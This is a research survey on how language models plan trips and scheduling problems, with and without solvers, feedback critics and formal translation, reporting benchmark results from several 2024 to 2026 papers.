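*ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured wasted travel in itineraries for a real city. It asked models to plan trips of two to four days in Philadelphia, with four attractions a day, and compared the distance travelled with that of an optimised route through the same places. The models' plans involved 15% to 38% more travel than necessary.

Much of the extra distance seems to come from putting sights on the wrong days. When GPT-4o wasn't asked for a short route, its plans were 12.1% longer than the shortest route when each day was taken separately, and 38.0% longer over the whole trip. These figures leave out days with missing or invented places, so they too cover only part of what the models wrote. They are also narrower than the orienteering gap, because a plan can follow the shortest route through a dull set of sights.

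The models are old, all from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o1. o1 stood out because its extra distance fell from 24.0% to 9.1% when the prompt asked for a short route, about the same as the 9.2% from a simple rule of always going to the nearest place next. But the share of its plans that passed the other checks fell from 18% to 4%, which a report on distance alone would have missed.

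### Missing search or too little reasoning

These shortfalls can be interpreted in two ways. One is that language models lack a search procedure. A solver can abandon a bad start and try another, while a model writes its route one place at a time, and each place constrains the rest. The other is that the shortfall shrinks as models reason for longer and train on better signals.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for the first reading in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*. One of their tests is job-shop scheduling, where each job needs several machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can fill in its answer in any order, and had it write up to ten schedules when its confidence in the first was low. It found an optimal schedule in 80.2% of 400 instances,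 compared with 77.0% for GPT-5.4, a far larger model, with extended thinking.

The same experiments also support the second reading. Without extended thinking, GPT-5.4 found a best schedule in only 11.0% of instances, or 30.0% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. An ordinary left-to-right model of 8 billion parameters went from 45.0% to 71.2% when it kept ten partial answers going instead of one. So writing from left to right doesn't rule out search, provided the model has room to try alternatives. The results by size show how far that goes:

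| Jobs × machines | GPT-5.4, best schedule found | With extended thinking | Thinking, within 5% of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 17% | 94% | 99% |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 73% | 96% |
| 6 × 6 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 8 × 8 | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The two readings are compatible. Thinking lets the model search through possible schedules, but as problems get larger, the number of schedules grows too fast for the search to keep up. With more reasoning, the model can handle larger problems before this happens. The overall figure of 77.0% therefore depends heavily on how many small instances the test contains, and it isn't a reliable guide to performance on larger ones.

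Model size also matters. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), small models that wrote schedules directly had median gaps of 111.2% to 395.8%. Writing a search program doesn't guarantee a good route either. In *FrontierOR* (2026), programs written by Claude Opus 4.6 left gaps of 6.83% to 20.43% on orienteering problems with 500 places.

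Unlike travel planning, job-shop scheduling has no opening hours, and no job can be left out. The closest evidence on time windows comes from *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models without a solver on 200 problems from ten fields. It counts every failure against the model, including unreadable answers. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65.0% of the problems, and those answers averaged 95.2% of the best possible value. Only 30.5% of its answers were both feasible and within 0.1% of the best possible value.

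Tso and colleagues' conclusion that feasibility is the main difficulty fits less well with their results on vehicle routing problems, which include time windows. GPT-5.2 found feasible solutions to 80% of these problems, but no model came within 0.1% of the best solution on any of them. There were only 20 such problems, and 0.1% is a strict standard that K-M-G would also fail. Still, a model that could search thoroughly would have found the best solution to some of them.

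Most of these models came out in 2025, and newer ones very likely do better. Nobody seems to have published gaps yet for late-2026 models on orienteering with opening hours, although the test would be easy to run on the instances Gao and colleagues used for their learned solver. Breaking the results down by number of places and width of the opening window, and counting failures, would show where the models now stop finding good plans.

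## Returning the checker's objections to the model

So far the checker's report on M-T-G has gone only to the person testing the model. A program can also send it back to the model and ask for a corrected plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed building planners around this exchange. They argued that language models are good at suggesting plans but bad at judging them, so separate checkers, which they call critics, should decide whether to accept the model's plans.

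### The loop

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, built such a loop for the requests in TravelPlanner. It works like this:

1. A program writes a prompt with the request, the available flights, hotels and restaurants, and an example of the required format.
2. The model writes a complete plan.
3. A format critic tests whether the other critics can read the plan. If they can't, the model has to try again.
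4. The remaining critics test the budget, the room type, the variety of restaurants and so on.
5. If every critic agrees, the loop ends and the traveller gets the plan. Otherwise a controller merges the objections into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan.

The loop stops after ten rounds if no plan has been accepted. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the prompts sent back to the model, for a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach. The prompt repeats the request and the rejected plan, then lists two objections: the room requires a longer stay, and the breakfast on the third day is not in the data.

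### Three ways to object to M-T-G

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish between critics that only reject a plan, critics that name one or all of its faults, and "constructive" critics that suggest a change. For M-T-G, the choice of message greatly affects how much the model still has to work out. The four sights allow 64 routes, 14 of them feasible.

| Message | Routes still open | Feasible routes among them |
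|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 63 | 14 |
| "The tower's last start is 10:30" | 31 | 14 |
| "Move the tower first" | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, we assume the model draws the full conclusion from the travel times, that no other sight can come before the tower. Even then, the model could drop the tower and return the weaker plan M-G.

The advice "Move the tower first" leads to the best plan, but only because someone has already found the repair. A critic that suggests untested changes can do harm. If the model had proposed K-M-T-G, the same advice would have produced T-K-M-G, which reaches the garden 45 minutes too late.

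*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared kinds of feedback on three types of puzzle, using GPT-4 and an exact checker. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In the Game of 24, it combines four numbers to make 24. Each figure comes from 100 problems, with up to 15 attempts at each.

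| Puzzle | One attempt | "Wrong" | First error named | All errors named | Fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that most of the gain comes from guessing repeatedly until the checker accepts something. That fits the graph colouring results well but not those for Blocksworld, where the model solved 27 more problems when told its first error than when told only "wrong". Blocksworld is also the closest of the three tasks to planning a day trip, since each move depends on the ones before it.

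Listing every error brought no further gain. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues found the same when GPT-4o-mini scheduled meetings. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong worked consistently worse than full feedback, but giving it just the first error worked about as well as listing them all.

The controller can also delete unusable options from the next prompt, such as a hotel that requires seven nights when the traveller is staying five. On TravelPlanner this raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 21.1% to 36.1%, though GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing. Deletion is safe only if no plan could use the option, so the controller shouldn't delete the tower, which works well as the first stop.

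A model can make that mistake by itself, by reading "too late for the tower" as "no tower". *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* presents a program that guards against such misreadings by treating each rule inferred from feedback as a guess and keeping it only if several trial answers that obey it draw no contradiction. On a film recommendation task, the program succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 23% for the best version that immediately adopted every rule. When the researchers corrupted half of the inferred rules, the rates fell to 60% and 8%.

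### Results on TravelPlanner

The original experiments used 180 requests and supplied all the necessary travel information in the prompt:

| Model | One attempt | Within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

With o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, the loop reached a 65% pass rate within ten rounds. Feedback raised the pass rate several-fold, but most requests still ended without a plan for every model except o1-preview. All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest.

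Later work got much better results from the same generation of models by allowing many more attempts. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write up to 800 plans per request. A program scored each plan and described its faults, and the model combined and revised the better ones. The pass rate rose from 5.6% to 95.6%, and sending the remaining requests to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro brought it to 100%. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote up to 800 independent plans instead, at least one plan passed for 55.6% of the requests. Repeated guessing therefore accounts for a good part of the gain, but building on earlier attempts also added a great deal for trips, unlike in graph colouring.

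Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-round experiment with the leading models of 2026. The closest result is from the test with a checker's feedback, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 90% and the small Qwen3-4B only 16%. The feedback loop evidently works only if the model can use an objection to improve its plan.

### Can a model criticise its own plans?

The loop would need no separate checker if the model could find its own faults. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so a model that plans badly might still check well. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this argument holds for programs that compute an answer, but that a language model mostly retrieves something resembling what it has seen, and the difficulty of the underlying problem doesn't affect retrieval. They add that a model spends a fixed time on each piece of text, so it can't take longer over a bare yes or no when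 the question is harder.

In early experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4's success rate fell from 16% to 2% on graph colouring and from 5% to 3% on the Game of 24 when it criticised its own answers. On Blocksworld it rose from 40% to 55%, still far below the 87% it reached with an exact checker. Graph colouring went so badly because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and the loop then continued until it had worse ones.

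Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They prompted the model to go through the plan action by action, checking that each action's conditions hold and writing down the resulting state. With a vote among five critiques deciding each verdict, this raised accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%. An exact checker in the same loop gave 91.5%. With up to seven blocks and no voting, the gap was larger, with self-critique reaching 79.5% and the exact checker 92.7%.

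In a separate test, the full instructions raised accuracy from 56.1% to 79.5%, while a prompt that only asked the model to evaluate the plan by reasoning through it raised accuracy to 57.5%. So self-criticism worked when the model carried out an exact checker's procedure in writing. For a day trip, the model would write out the arrival, start and departure times at every stop. Writing out every step also answers the argument about fixed time, because the model then spends longer on longer plans.

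Newer models are better still at checking, and two Gemini models rarely misjudged whether a trip was possible, so the claim that language models cannot check plans is too strong. But Bohnet and colleagues found that the most common remaining error was accepting a wrong plan. The traveller would then receive a plan that an exact checker would have rejected. An ordinary program can add up the times with very little computation, so there is little reason to use a model for this. When *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* replaced a rule-based fault detector with a language model on the film task, success fell from 57% to 21%.

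Feedback from outside the model also helps models that can find many of their own faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which tested tasks other than planning, a large model fixed the problem in a faulty answer 70% of the time without being told what it was, and 89% of the time when told. A small model fixed it 26% of the time without being told and 53% when told.

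### What acceptance guarantees

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues describe every plan that leaves the loop as guaranteed correct, which means only that it breaks none of the rules the critics test, according to the critics' data. Such a plan can still be wrong, as the Myrtle Beach prompt shows. The rejected room was called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute", and the critics objected only to its minimum stay. Brooklyn is in New York, but the benchmark's records evidently list the room in Myrtle Beach, so it would have passed with a shorter minimum stay.

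The guarantee also covers only accepted plans. Kambhampati and colleagues say that whether the loop finds one depends on the model's guesses. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three in four requests ended without an accepted plan.

A further problem with the pass rates is that the critics in these experiments were the benchmark's own scoring code, so any plan they accepted was certain to pass the test. The 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the share of requests for which the model produced a plan the critics accepted. It measures how often the model can satisfy a known set of rules when given feedback on which ones it has broken, and it isn't independent evidence that the plans are good. The comparison with a single attempt is between a model that received feedback from the scoring code and one that didn't.

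A fairer test would keep some of the rules out of the loop and use them only for scoring. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues came close to this in an early experiment, when they ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with only the critics that check practical sense, such as whether the plan is complete and varies its restaurants. The share of plans that met all of these rules rose from 3.9% to 16.7%. The share that met all the traveller's personal requirements, about which the model got no feedback, rose from 2.8% to 5.0%, or four more plans out of 180. The model was weak and the numbers are small, but most of the improvement was on the rules the critics checked.

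A faulty critic does more damage inside a loop than in a one-off test, because the model keeps revising until its answer passes. The scoring code for the meeting-scheduling task accepted only one time per problem, although some problems had several correct times. Used as a critic, it would have led the model to revise correct answers. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues corrected the code to accept every valid time.

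### Critics written by a model

A language model can help write the critics. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each critic, the format of the plans and the functions it could call. It wrote eight critics, covering things such as budget, cuisine and transport. After small corrections, mostly to syntax and function calls, they worked as well as the benchmark's own critics.

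Having a model write critics is better than asking it to judge each plan, since a person can test a critic before anyone relies on it. But the researchers could tell that the new critics were right because they already had correct ones to compare them with. For a new kind of trip, there would be no correct critics to compare with, and a model that misunderstood a rule could make the same mistake in both the plan and the critic.

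### Cycles, stopping and cost

A model can alternate between invalid plans when the checker's objections are correct but don't show that it has to leave something out. Suppose the model keeps trying to fit in all four sights and proposes T-K-M-G. The checker objects that the garden's last start is 14:00, so the model moves the garden ahead of the museum. The new plan, T-K-G-M, reaches the museum at 13:50, and the checker objects that the museum's last start is 13:00. The model then moves the museum ahead of the garden, which brings back T-K-M-G.

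A controller can detect when the model repeats a rejected plan by storing the rejected plans and comparing each new one with them. It can also include them in the prompt, which helped GPT-4o-mini with scheduling, though including more than the last ten added little. If the model still repeats a plan, asking for a different selection of sights or starting afresh makes more sense than repeating the objection.

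Even very good feedback eventually stops helping. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at mathematical, scientific and general knowledge questions. Another model, which could see the right answers, explained each mistake. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On multiple-choice questions, the models often stuck to one or two wrong options after being told they were wrong. Lee and colleagues rarely saw progress after 80 revisions of a travel plan, so for comparison they ran ten separate attempts of 80 revisions each rather than a single attempt of 800.

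The right limit depends on what another round costs and how likely it is to succeed. If every round had the same chance $p$ of producing an acceptable plan, a limit of $k$ rounds would give

$$\frac{\text{expected calls}}{\text{expected accepted plans}} = \frac{\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)/p}{1-(1-p)^k} = \frac{1}{p}$$

Raising the limit on rounds increases the number of model calls per accepted plan, because easy requests leave the loop early and the later rounds go to hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used all ten rounds on 135 of the 180 requests. If its first attempts succeeded as often as when it was allowed only one attempt, the 45 accepted plans took at least 1,432 calls, or about 32 each. Every call included the travel data again.

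Self-criticism requires extra model calls to check each plan. On 1,000 Blocksworld problems, Bohnet and colleagues used 6,300 calls with one critique per plan and 14,000 with five. The extra critiques raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6%, at about 157 more calls for each additional correct plan. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* similarly argues that o1's accuracy alone is misleading because its answers are so expensive.

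Prices per call have changed since then, but a loop still costs the most on requests that have no solution, because it uses every round. Its failure also doesn't show whether the trip is impossible or the model just didn't find a plan. A solver can prove almost instantly that the four sights won't all fit in the day. Kambhampati and colleagues say that where a solver can handle the problem, it can be orders of magnitude cheaper than their loop.

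## Having the model write the problem and a solver find the plan

In a feedback loop, the language model still does the planning, and if a request is impossible, the loop runs until it reaches its limit. Alternatively, the model can write the problem formally, and a solver can then find a plan or prove that the request is impossible.

### From a request to code

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built a system of this kind for TravelPlanner. It uses Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. A request passes through four stages:

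1. The language model turns the request into a list of steps in ordinary language, such as fixing the travel dates or limiting the cost.
2. The model turns each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and so on and adds constraints to Z3.
3. Z3 searches for values that satisfy all the constraints.
4. The model writes those values out as an itinerary.

The model learns both translations from worked examples in its prompt. One example covers a three-day trip to one city, with the first journey on day 0 and the last on day 2. Given a five-day trip to two cities, the model correctly put the first journey on day 0, the last on day 4 and the remaining one somewhere in between.

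For the four-sight day, part of the code could look like this:

```python
# If she visits the tower, she starts between minute 30 and minute 90
s.add(Implies(visit_T, And(start_T >= 30, start_T <= 90)))

# If she visits tower and museum, one visit ends in time for the other
s.add(Implies(And(visit_T, visit_M),
              Or(start_T + 60 + 25 <= start_M,
                 start_M + 120 + 25 <= start_T)))

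# If she visits the museum, she can be back at the hotel by minute 360
s.add(Implies(visit_M, start_M + 120 + 20 <= 360))
```

The tower opens at minute 0, but it takes her 30 minutes to get there. In the second constraint, 60 and 120 are the lengths of the two visits and 25 is the travel time between them. Every other pair of sights needs a similar constraint.

These constraints rule out unworkable plans but don't favour good ones. A plan to stay at the hotel all day satisfies all of them. *LLMAP* (2025) reports this problem from a test of Hao and colleagues' approach on its own routes. The solver tended to return routes that went straight from start to finish and skipped the stops. Requiring more of the stops produced routes that broke rules about which stop had to come first. Z3 can't return a plan that breaks a required constraint, so those rules were probably missing from the formal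 version or optional in it.

The program can fix this by adding a score requirement to the problem. Suppose Z3 first returns M-G, with 90 points. The program then requires more than 90 points, and Z3 returns a better plan, perhaps K-M-G. The program keeps raising the requirement until it reaches more than 120 points. Z3 then proves that no plan meets it, so T-M-G, with 120 points, is the best.

### What 93% on TravelPlanner means

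With Claude 3 Opus as the language model, the system of Hao and colleagues passed 93.9% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. These are its final pass rates with three models, next to that of o1-preview working alone:

| Planner | 180 validation requests | 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Large with Z3 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
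| o1-preview alone | 10.0% | – |

o1-preview had all the travel data it needed, and it reached 65% when critics sent its mistakes back. It is long obsolete, but models working alone still had trouble in early 2026 once a trip had ten or more mandatory constraints, as *WorldTravel* found.

The comparison favours the solver system in one respect, because most of the test requests recombined parts that a person had already formalised, including the benchmark's commonsense rules. Hao and colleagues built the system's prompts from three requests in TravelPlanner's training set and tuned them on others. The worked examples cover nearly every step a request can call for, and the benchmark has only five kinds of personal requirement. The results therefore show that a 2024 model could reliably adapt a known formulation to a new request, which is useful but easier than formalising a trip from scratch.

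The exact wording of the prompts mattered less. When GPT-4o paraphrased all of them again for each request, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7%. The system could also handle requirements not in the examples, such as non-stop flights or particular airlines, after the researchers added a few lines describing them.

Tests on four other kinds of problem, including the travelling salesman problem and task allocation, give better evidence that the method carries over to new problems. The prompt contained one travel example and a short description of the new problem. In 25 cases of each kind, GPT-4o's code led to the best solution 100% of the time for the travelling salesman problem, 92% for two of the others and 72% for the last, a warehouse problem.

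Solving took 38 seconds on average. Hao and colleagues stopped Z3 after 30 minutes, a limit that only 1.3% of requests reached. Few travellers would wait that long, and a timeout doesn't prove that the trip is impossible.

A plan from the solver could still be wrong. With Claude 3 Opus, the system delivered plans for 173 of the 180 validation requests. Five of those plans failed the benchmark's checks, probably because the code misstated the request or one of the benchmark's rules.

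### Filling in a form

The model can fill in a form instead of writing code. In *To the Globe (TTG)*, from Meta, the form has fields such as dates, cities, budget, hotel ratings and airlines. A mixed-integer program that people wrote in advance takes its inputs from the form and finds the cheapest trip that fits. The whole system replies in about five seconds, including about 0.6 seconds for the solver. That is far quicker than Z3's 38 seconds, but TTG plans only flights and hotels, while TravelPlanner also involves restaurants and sights.

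A form is also easier to control than code. As the model writes, the program allows only text that keeps the form valid, so the solver can read every form. Without this restriction, 0.9% of the forms were invalid.

Training used about 174,000 pairs of requests and forms. In a test on 21,800 more, the model got every field right 92.0% of the time. Accuracy fell from 95.9% for requests with four airline conditions to 77.0% for those with seven. Some errors were unavoidable because another language model, Llama-3 70B, had written the requests from completed forms and sometimes left out a condition, such as avoiding overnight flights. But requests written from a form are also tidier than what real travellers type, so accuracy in actual use could be higher or lower than 92.0%.

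A wrong field often made the trip worse. The researchers scored each trip by dividing the cost of the cheapest suitable trip by the cost of the trip the system found, and gave a zero to any trip that broke a condition. The average score was 0.979 overall, but 0.726 for requests with at least one wrong field. They also had 1,385 frequent travellers rate how well some of the itineraries satisfied the request, using five grades. About 53% of the ratings were the highest grade, and 13% were in the bottom three.

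A form covers only the requests its designers thought of. If a traveller asks for two hotel rooms next to each other and the form has no field for that, the solver will plan the trip without that requirement.

### Letting a planner choose the sights

*TRIP-PAL* (de la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) decides which sights are worth visiting when there isn't time for all of them, which is the orienteering problem without opening hours. To the Globe instead minimises cost, and Hao and colleagues' system looks for any plan that meets the request. In *TRIP-PAL*, GPT-4 lists sights in a city, scores each from 1 to 10 for popularity, and estimates how long a visit takes. An automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then finds the best plan for the day.

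Such planners usually minimise a cost and treat every goal as compulsory. TRIP-PAL therefore adds an artificial action that skips a sight and adds a penalty to the plan's cost. If the penalty equals the sight's score, the plan with the lowest cost also has the highest score. In the four-sight day, T-M-G would incur a penalty of 25 for skipping the market, and K-M-G would incur 30 for skipping the tower. If a traveller asks for more sights than a plan can include, the planner can then return the best selection instead of finding no plan.

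TRIP-PAL actually sets the cost of a visit to 11 minus the sight's score, so the planner maximises the total score only if the penalty for skipping any sight is exactly 11. A higher penalty would favour plans with more sights, even if their total score was lower.

De la Rosa and colleagues tested the system on 100 one-day trips in 20 cities, each with ten sights and eight hours. GPT-4 working alone received the same information but produced a valid plan for only 14 of the trips. Most of its other plans cut visits short. One allowed 15 minutes for the Toronto Islands instead of the required three hours. Another was invalid only because it gave the Tower of London an hour and a half instead of two hours, and most tourists would have been happy with it. Even when the researchers ignored all such violations, the planner's selection scored higher than GPT-4's on 79 of the 100 trips.

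These plans were the best possible for GPT-4's scores and for travel times that the researchers drew at random, so nobody could have followed them in the real cities. The planner also slowed down quickly as the number of sights grew, from under a second for ten to as much as 800 seconds for 18. Specialised orienteering programs can handle hundreds of places, so a general-purpose planner is a poor choice for anything larger than a short list.

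### Two reasons why four sights don't fit

If a traveller insists on all four sights, no plan exists, and the solver can report an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that can't all hold together. To get this core, the program labels each constraint, and Z3 returns the labels of those it used in its proof.

If we take the travel times and the lengths of the visits as fixed, this request has two separate cores:

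| Constraints in the core | Why they can't all hold |
|---|---|
| All four sights; back at the hotel by 360 | The shortest round trip takes 415 minutes, even if everything is always open |
| All four sights; the latest start time of each | She has to begin with the tower and then the market, after which she can reach the museum or the garden in time, but not both |

The second core doesn't involve the return time. After the tower and the market, going to the museum first makes her 45 minutes late for the garden, and going to the garden first makes her 50 minutes late for the museum.

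A solver may report only one of these cores. Suppose it reports the one with the return time. The traveller decides to stay out until 20:00, tries again, and learns that the trip is still impossible, this time because of the opening hours. The first explanation was correct but incomplete, since no later return time would have made the trip possible.

A repair has to change at least one constraint in every core. Both cores contain the demand for all four sights, so dropping any one sight is enough. She can score 120 without the market, 115 without the tower, 105 without the garden and 95 without the museum. If she wants all four, she needs two changes. For example, the garden would have to let her start as late as 14:45, and she would get back to the hotel at 16:10.

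A planner can look for such repairs directly instead of explaining one core at a time. It assigns a penalty for breaking each constraint that the traveller might relax, and the solver then finds the plan with the lowest total penalty. But somebody has to set the penalties, and only the traveller knows whether she would rather miss the market or be late for dinner.

The labels also affect how useful a core is. If the program puts all the opening hours under a single label, the traveller learns only that opening hours are part of the problem. If the earliest and latest start times for each sight have their own labels, she can see that only the latest start times matter.

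### Repairing an impossible request

Hao and colleagues have the language model turn the solver's core into a suggestion. In one example, the core shows that the first journey has no valid flight. The model looks up flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, finds none, searches for cities that do have a flight, and proposes one of them instead. The user can accept, refuse or state a preference. The model then changes the code and the solver runs again.

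The repair tests used 39 impossible requests for international Christmas trips and 12 TravelPlanner requests altered to be impossible. One simulated user accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destinations. A repair counted as successful if the system ended up with a feasible plan.

| Version | Christmas trips | TravelPlanner trips |
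|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Model doesn't see the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| User answers only yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| No solver, one round | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The core clearly helped with the Christmas trips. For the TravelPlanner trips, the difference between 80.0% and 85.0% is three conversations out of 60, which could easily be chance. The version without a solver did much worse, but it also had only one round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the solver from the effect of repeated attempts.

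Of the 39 Christmas requests, 27 were impossible for more than one reason. This may be why extra rounds helped, since a system that is shown one reason at a time needs several rounds to address them all.

The success rates don't measure how much of the original trip the system kept. If a user cares only about the budget, the system can succeed by sending them to a different city. A real traveller would probably object to more than one kind of change.

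### Models that recognise impossible requests

Without a solver, recent models can often tell that a trip is impossible. On the 267 impossible tasks in TREK, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 refused and gave the right cause 97.0% of the time, while the other 14 models ranged from 23.2% to 93.6%. Most of GPT-5.6's plans for the solvable tasks had workable times, so it wasn't refusing everything.

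However, the causes of impossible tasks in TREK are fairly easy to detect. A failed search reveals a missing place or flight, and some arithmetic shows that a budget is too small. No task is impossible for the same reason as the example of the four sights, where every place exists and is open but no order of visits works.

Models are worse at judging whether a problem is solvable when ruling out a solution means eliminating a huge number of combinations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, tested this on graph colouring with three colours. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.8% of the impossible cases but only 5.9% of the solvable ones, because it answered "impossible" almost every time. With extended reasoning, those figures rose to 100% and 28.3%. A travel planner with this bias would reject most feasible trips, yet it would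 score almost perfectly on a test containing only impossible requests.

They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on cases that an exact method had labelled as solvable or impossible. With eight answers per case, the model was right on 95.8% of the solvable colourings and 81.9% of the impossible ones. On a problem from quantum computing, it recognised 99.8% of the impossible cases, while the solver Gurobi proved only 17.2% of them impossible within a minute. The model's rate dropped to 75.6% on cases unlike those in its training.

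A trained model can spot impossible requests much faster than a solver, but its answer is a prediction without proof. It makes sense to use the prediction to decide what to try first, and to have a solver confirm that a trip is impossible before telling the traveller.

### Four things a model can write

The model can fill in a form, write free code, or do something in between. With more freedom, it can handle more kinds of request but also make more mistakes. At the restrictive end, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) adapts Hao and colleagues' system by replacing the generated code with a fixed Z3 program, so the model only extracts the requirements from the request. After a cancellation, this version replans the whole trip without trying to keep the old plan.

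*CRAFT*, a route planner for California's roads, gives the model more to write. In one example, a driver with an electric car at 10% charge wants to stop at a park with a playground and then at a Thai restaurant. A solver built for ordered stops can't handle the battery, and one that tracks only what a journey uses up can't handle recharging. CRAFT therefore has the model write four short functions for each request, which set up the starting state, update it along each stretch of road, compare two partial routes, and recognise a finished route. A fixed search program then uses these functions to find a route. CRAFT answered up to 93% of its main set of requests correctly, while the best rival answered at most 42%.

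The search program is reliable only if the four functions are correct. Suppose the function that compares partial routes for the four-sight day ranked them only by how early the traveller leaves a sight. The search would then discard T-M and never build T-M-G, because the traveller leaves the museum at 235 on T-M but can leave at 180 by going straight there.

A model that writes the whole formal problem can use a declarative language, stating only the variables and constraints, or write Python that calls a solver. It can also write its own search algorithm without a solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these three options on 4,577 instances of 100 kinds of combinatorial problem. The declarative language was MiniZinc, and the MiniZinc and Python programs used the same solver, from Google's OR-Tools. Each program had 256 seconds per instance. In the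 table, the first figure is the share of instances with a correct answer, and the second is the share of returned answers that were correct.

| The model writes | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own search in Python | 29.1%, 60.9% | 63.4%, 81.2% | 60.6%, 85.6% |
| Python calls to a solver | 43.9%, 83.9% | 70.2%, 89.3% | 71.6%, 87.8% |
| A MiniZinc model | 30.0%, 88.8% | 52.2%, 92.4% | 54.4%, 92.5% |

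Every model solved the most instances when it wrote Python calls to a solver. With MiniZinc, the models solved fewer, but the answers they did return were the most likely to be right. Both approaches used the same solver, so Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' greater fluency in Python. They also found that most missing answers were timeouts, so the MiniZinc versions may have been harder to solve as well as harder to write.

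For a traveller, a missing answer is usually better than a wrong one. GPT-5.3-Codex gave wrong answers for 14.7% of all instances when it did its own search, 8.4% with Python calls and 4.3% with MiniZinc. If a good checker can catch most unworkable plans, though, the number of correct answers matters more.

### When the model tries to speed up the search

Wang and colleagues also ran every combination with a prompt that asked for a program that was both correct and efficient. The typical gain in speed was only 3% to 12%. With plain Python and with solver calls, 40% to 63% of the instances solved under both prompts took longer with the efficiency prompt.

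The effect on correctness depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers with solver calls fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the share of its returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. For the two stronger models, no figure changed by more than 3.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call this pattern a "heuristic trap" and advise against asking a model for search optimisations unless someone checks them separately. Their results support that advice for the weaker model, but for the stronger ones the main argument against asking is that there is little to gain.

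A common mistake was to add a limit that the model hadn't proved. For the four-sight day, a model might notice that the museum takes almost two and a half hours with travel, assume that every sight takes as long, and add a rule allowing at most two sights in the six hours. The solver would then search fewer plans, return M-G, with 90 points, and prove it optimal. A checker would pass the plan because it is feasible, and a certificate would confirm the proof because the false rule is now one of the constraints. Comparing the result with any plan that scores more, such as K-M-G, would expose the mistake.

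When the models wrote their own search, some replaced an exhaustive search with a quicker one that could miss the best plan. That can be reasonable for a large trip, but the program should then report its plan as the best found so far.

The models in this study could revise a program up to four times, but only if it crashed, produced badly formed output or ran too slowly. They got no feedback when an answer was wrong. Testing the answers against small cases with known solutions as well would presumably have caught some of these errors.

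### Frontier models as algorithm designers

Other work shows that the best models can design very good algorithms. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave models exact mathematical descriptions of problems in stock control, queueing and choosing which products to offer. In the harder version, the model had to write a single algorithm for a whole class of problems before seeing the instances. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best method from the papers that supplied the instances in almost every case. Some of those methods were exact, so the model could at best match them.

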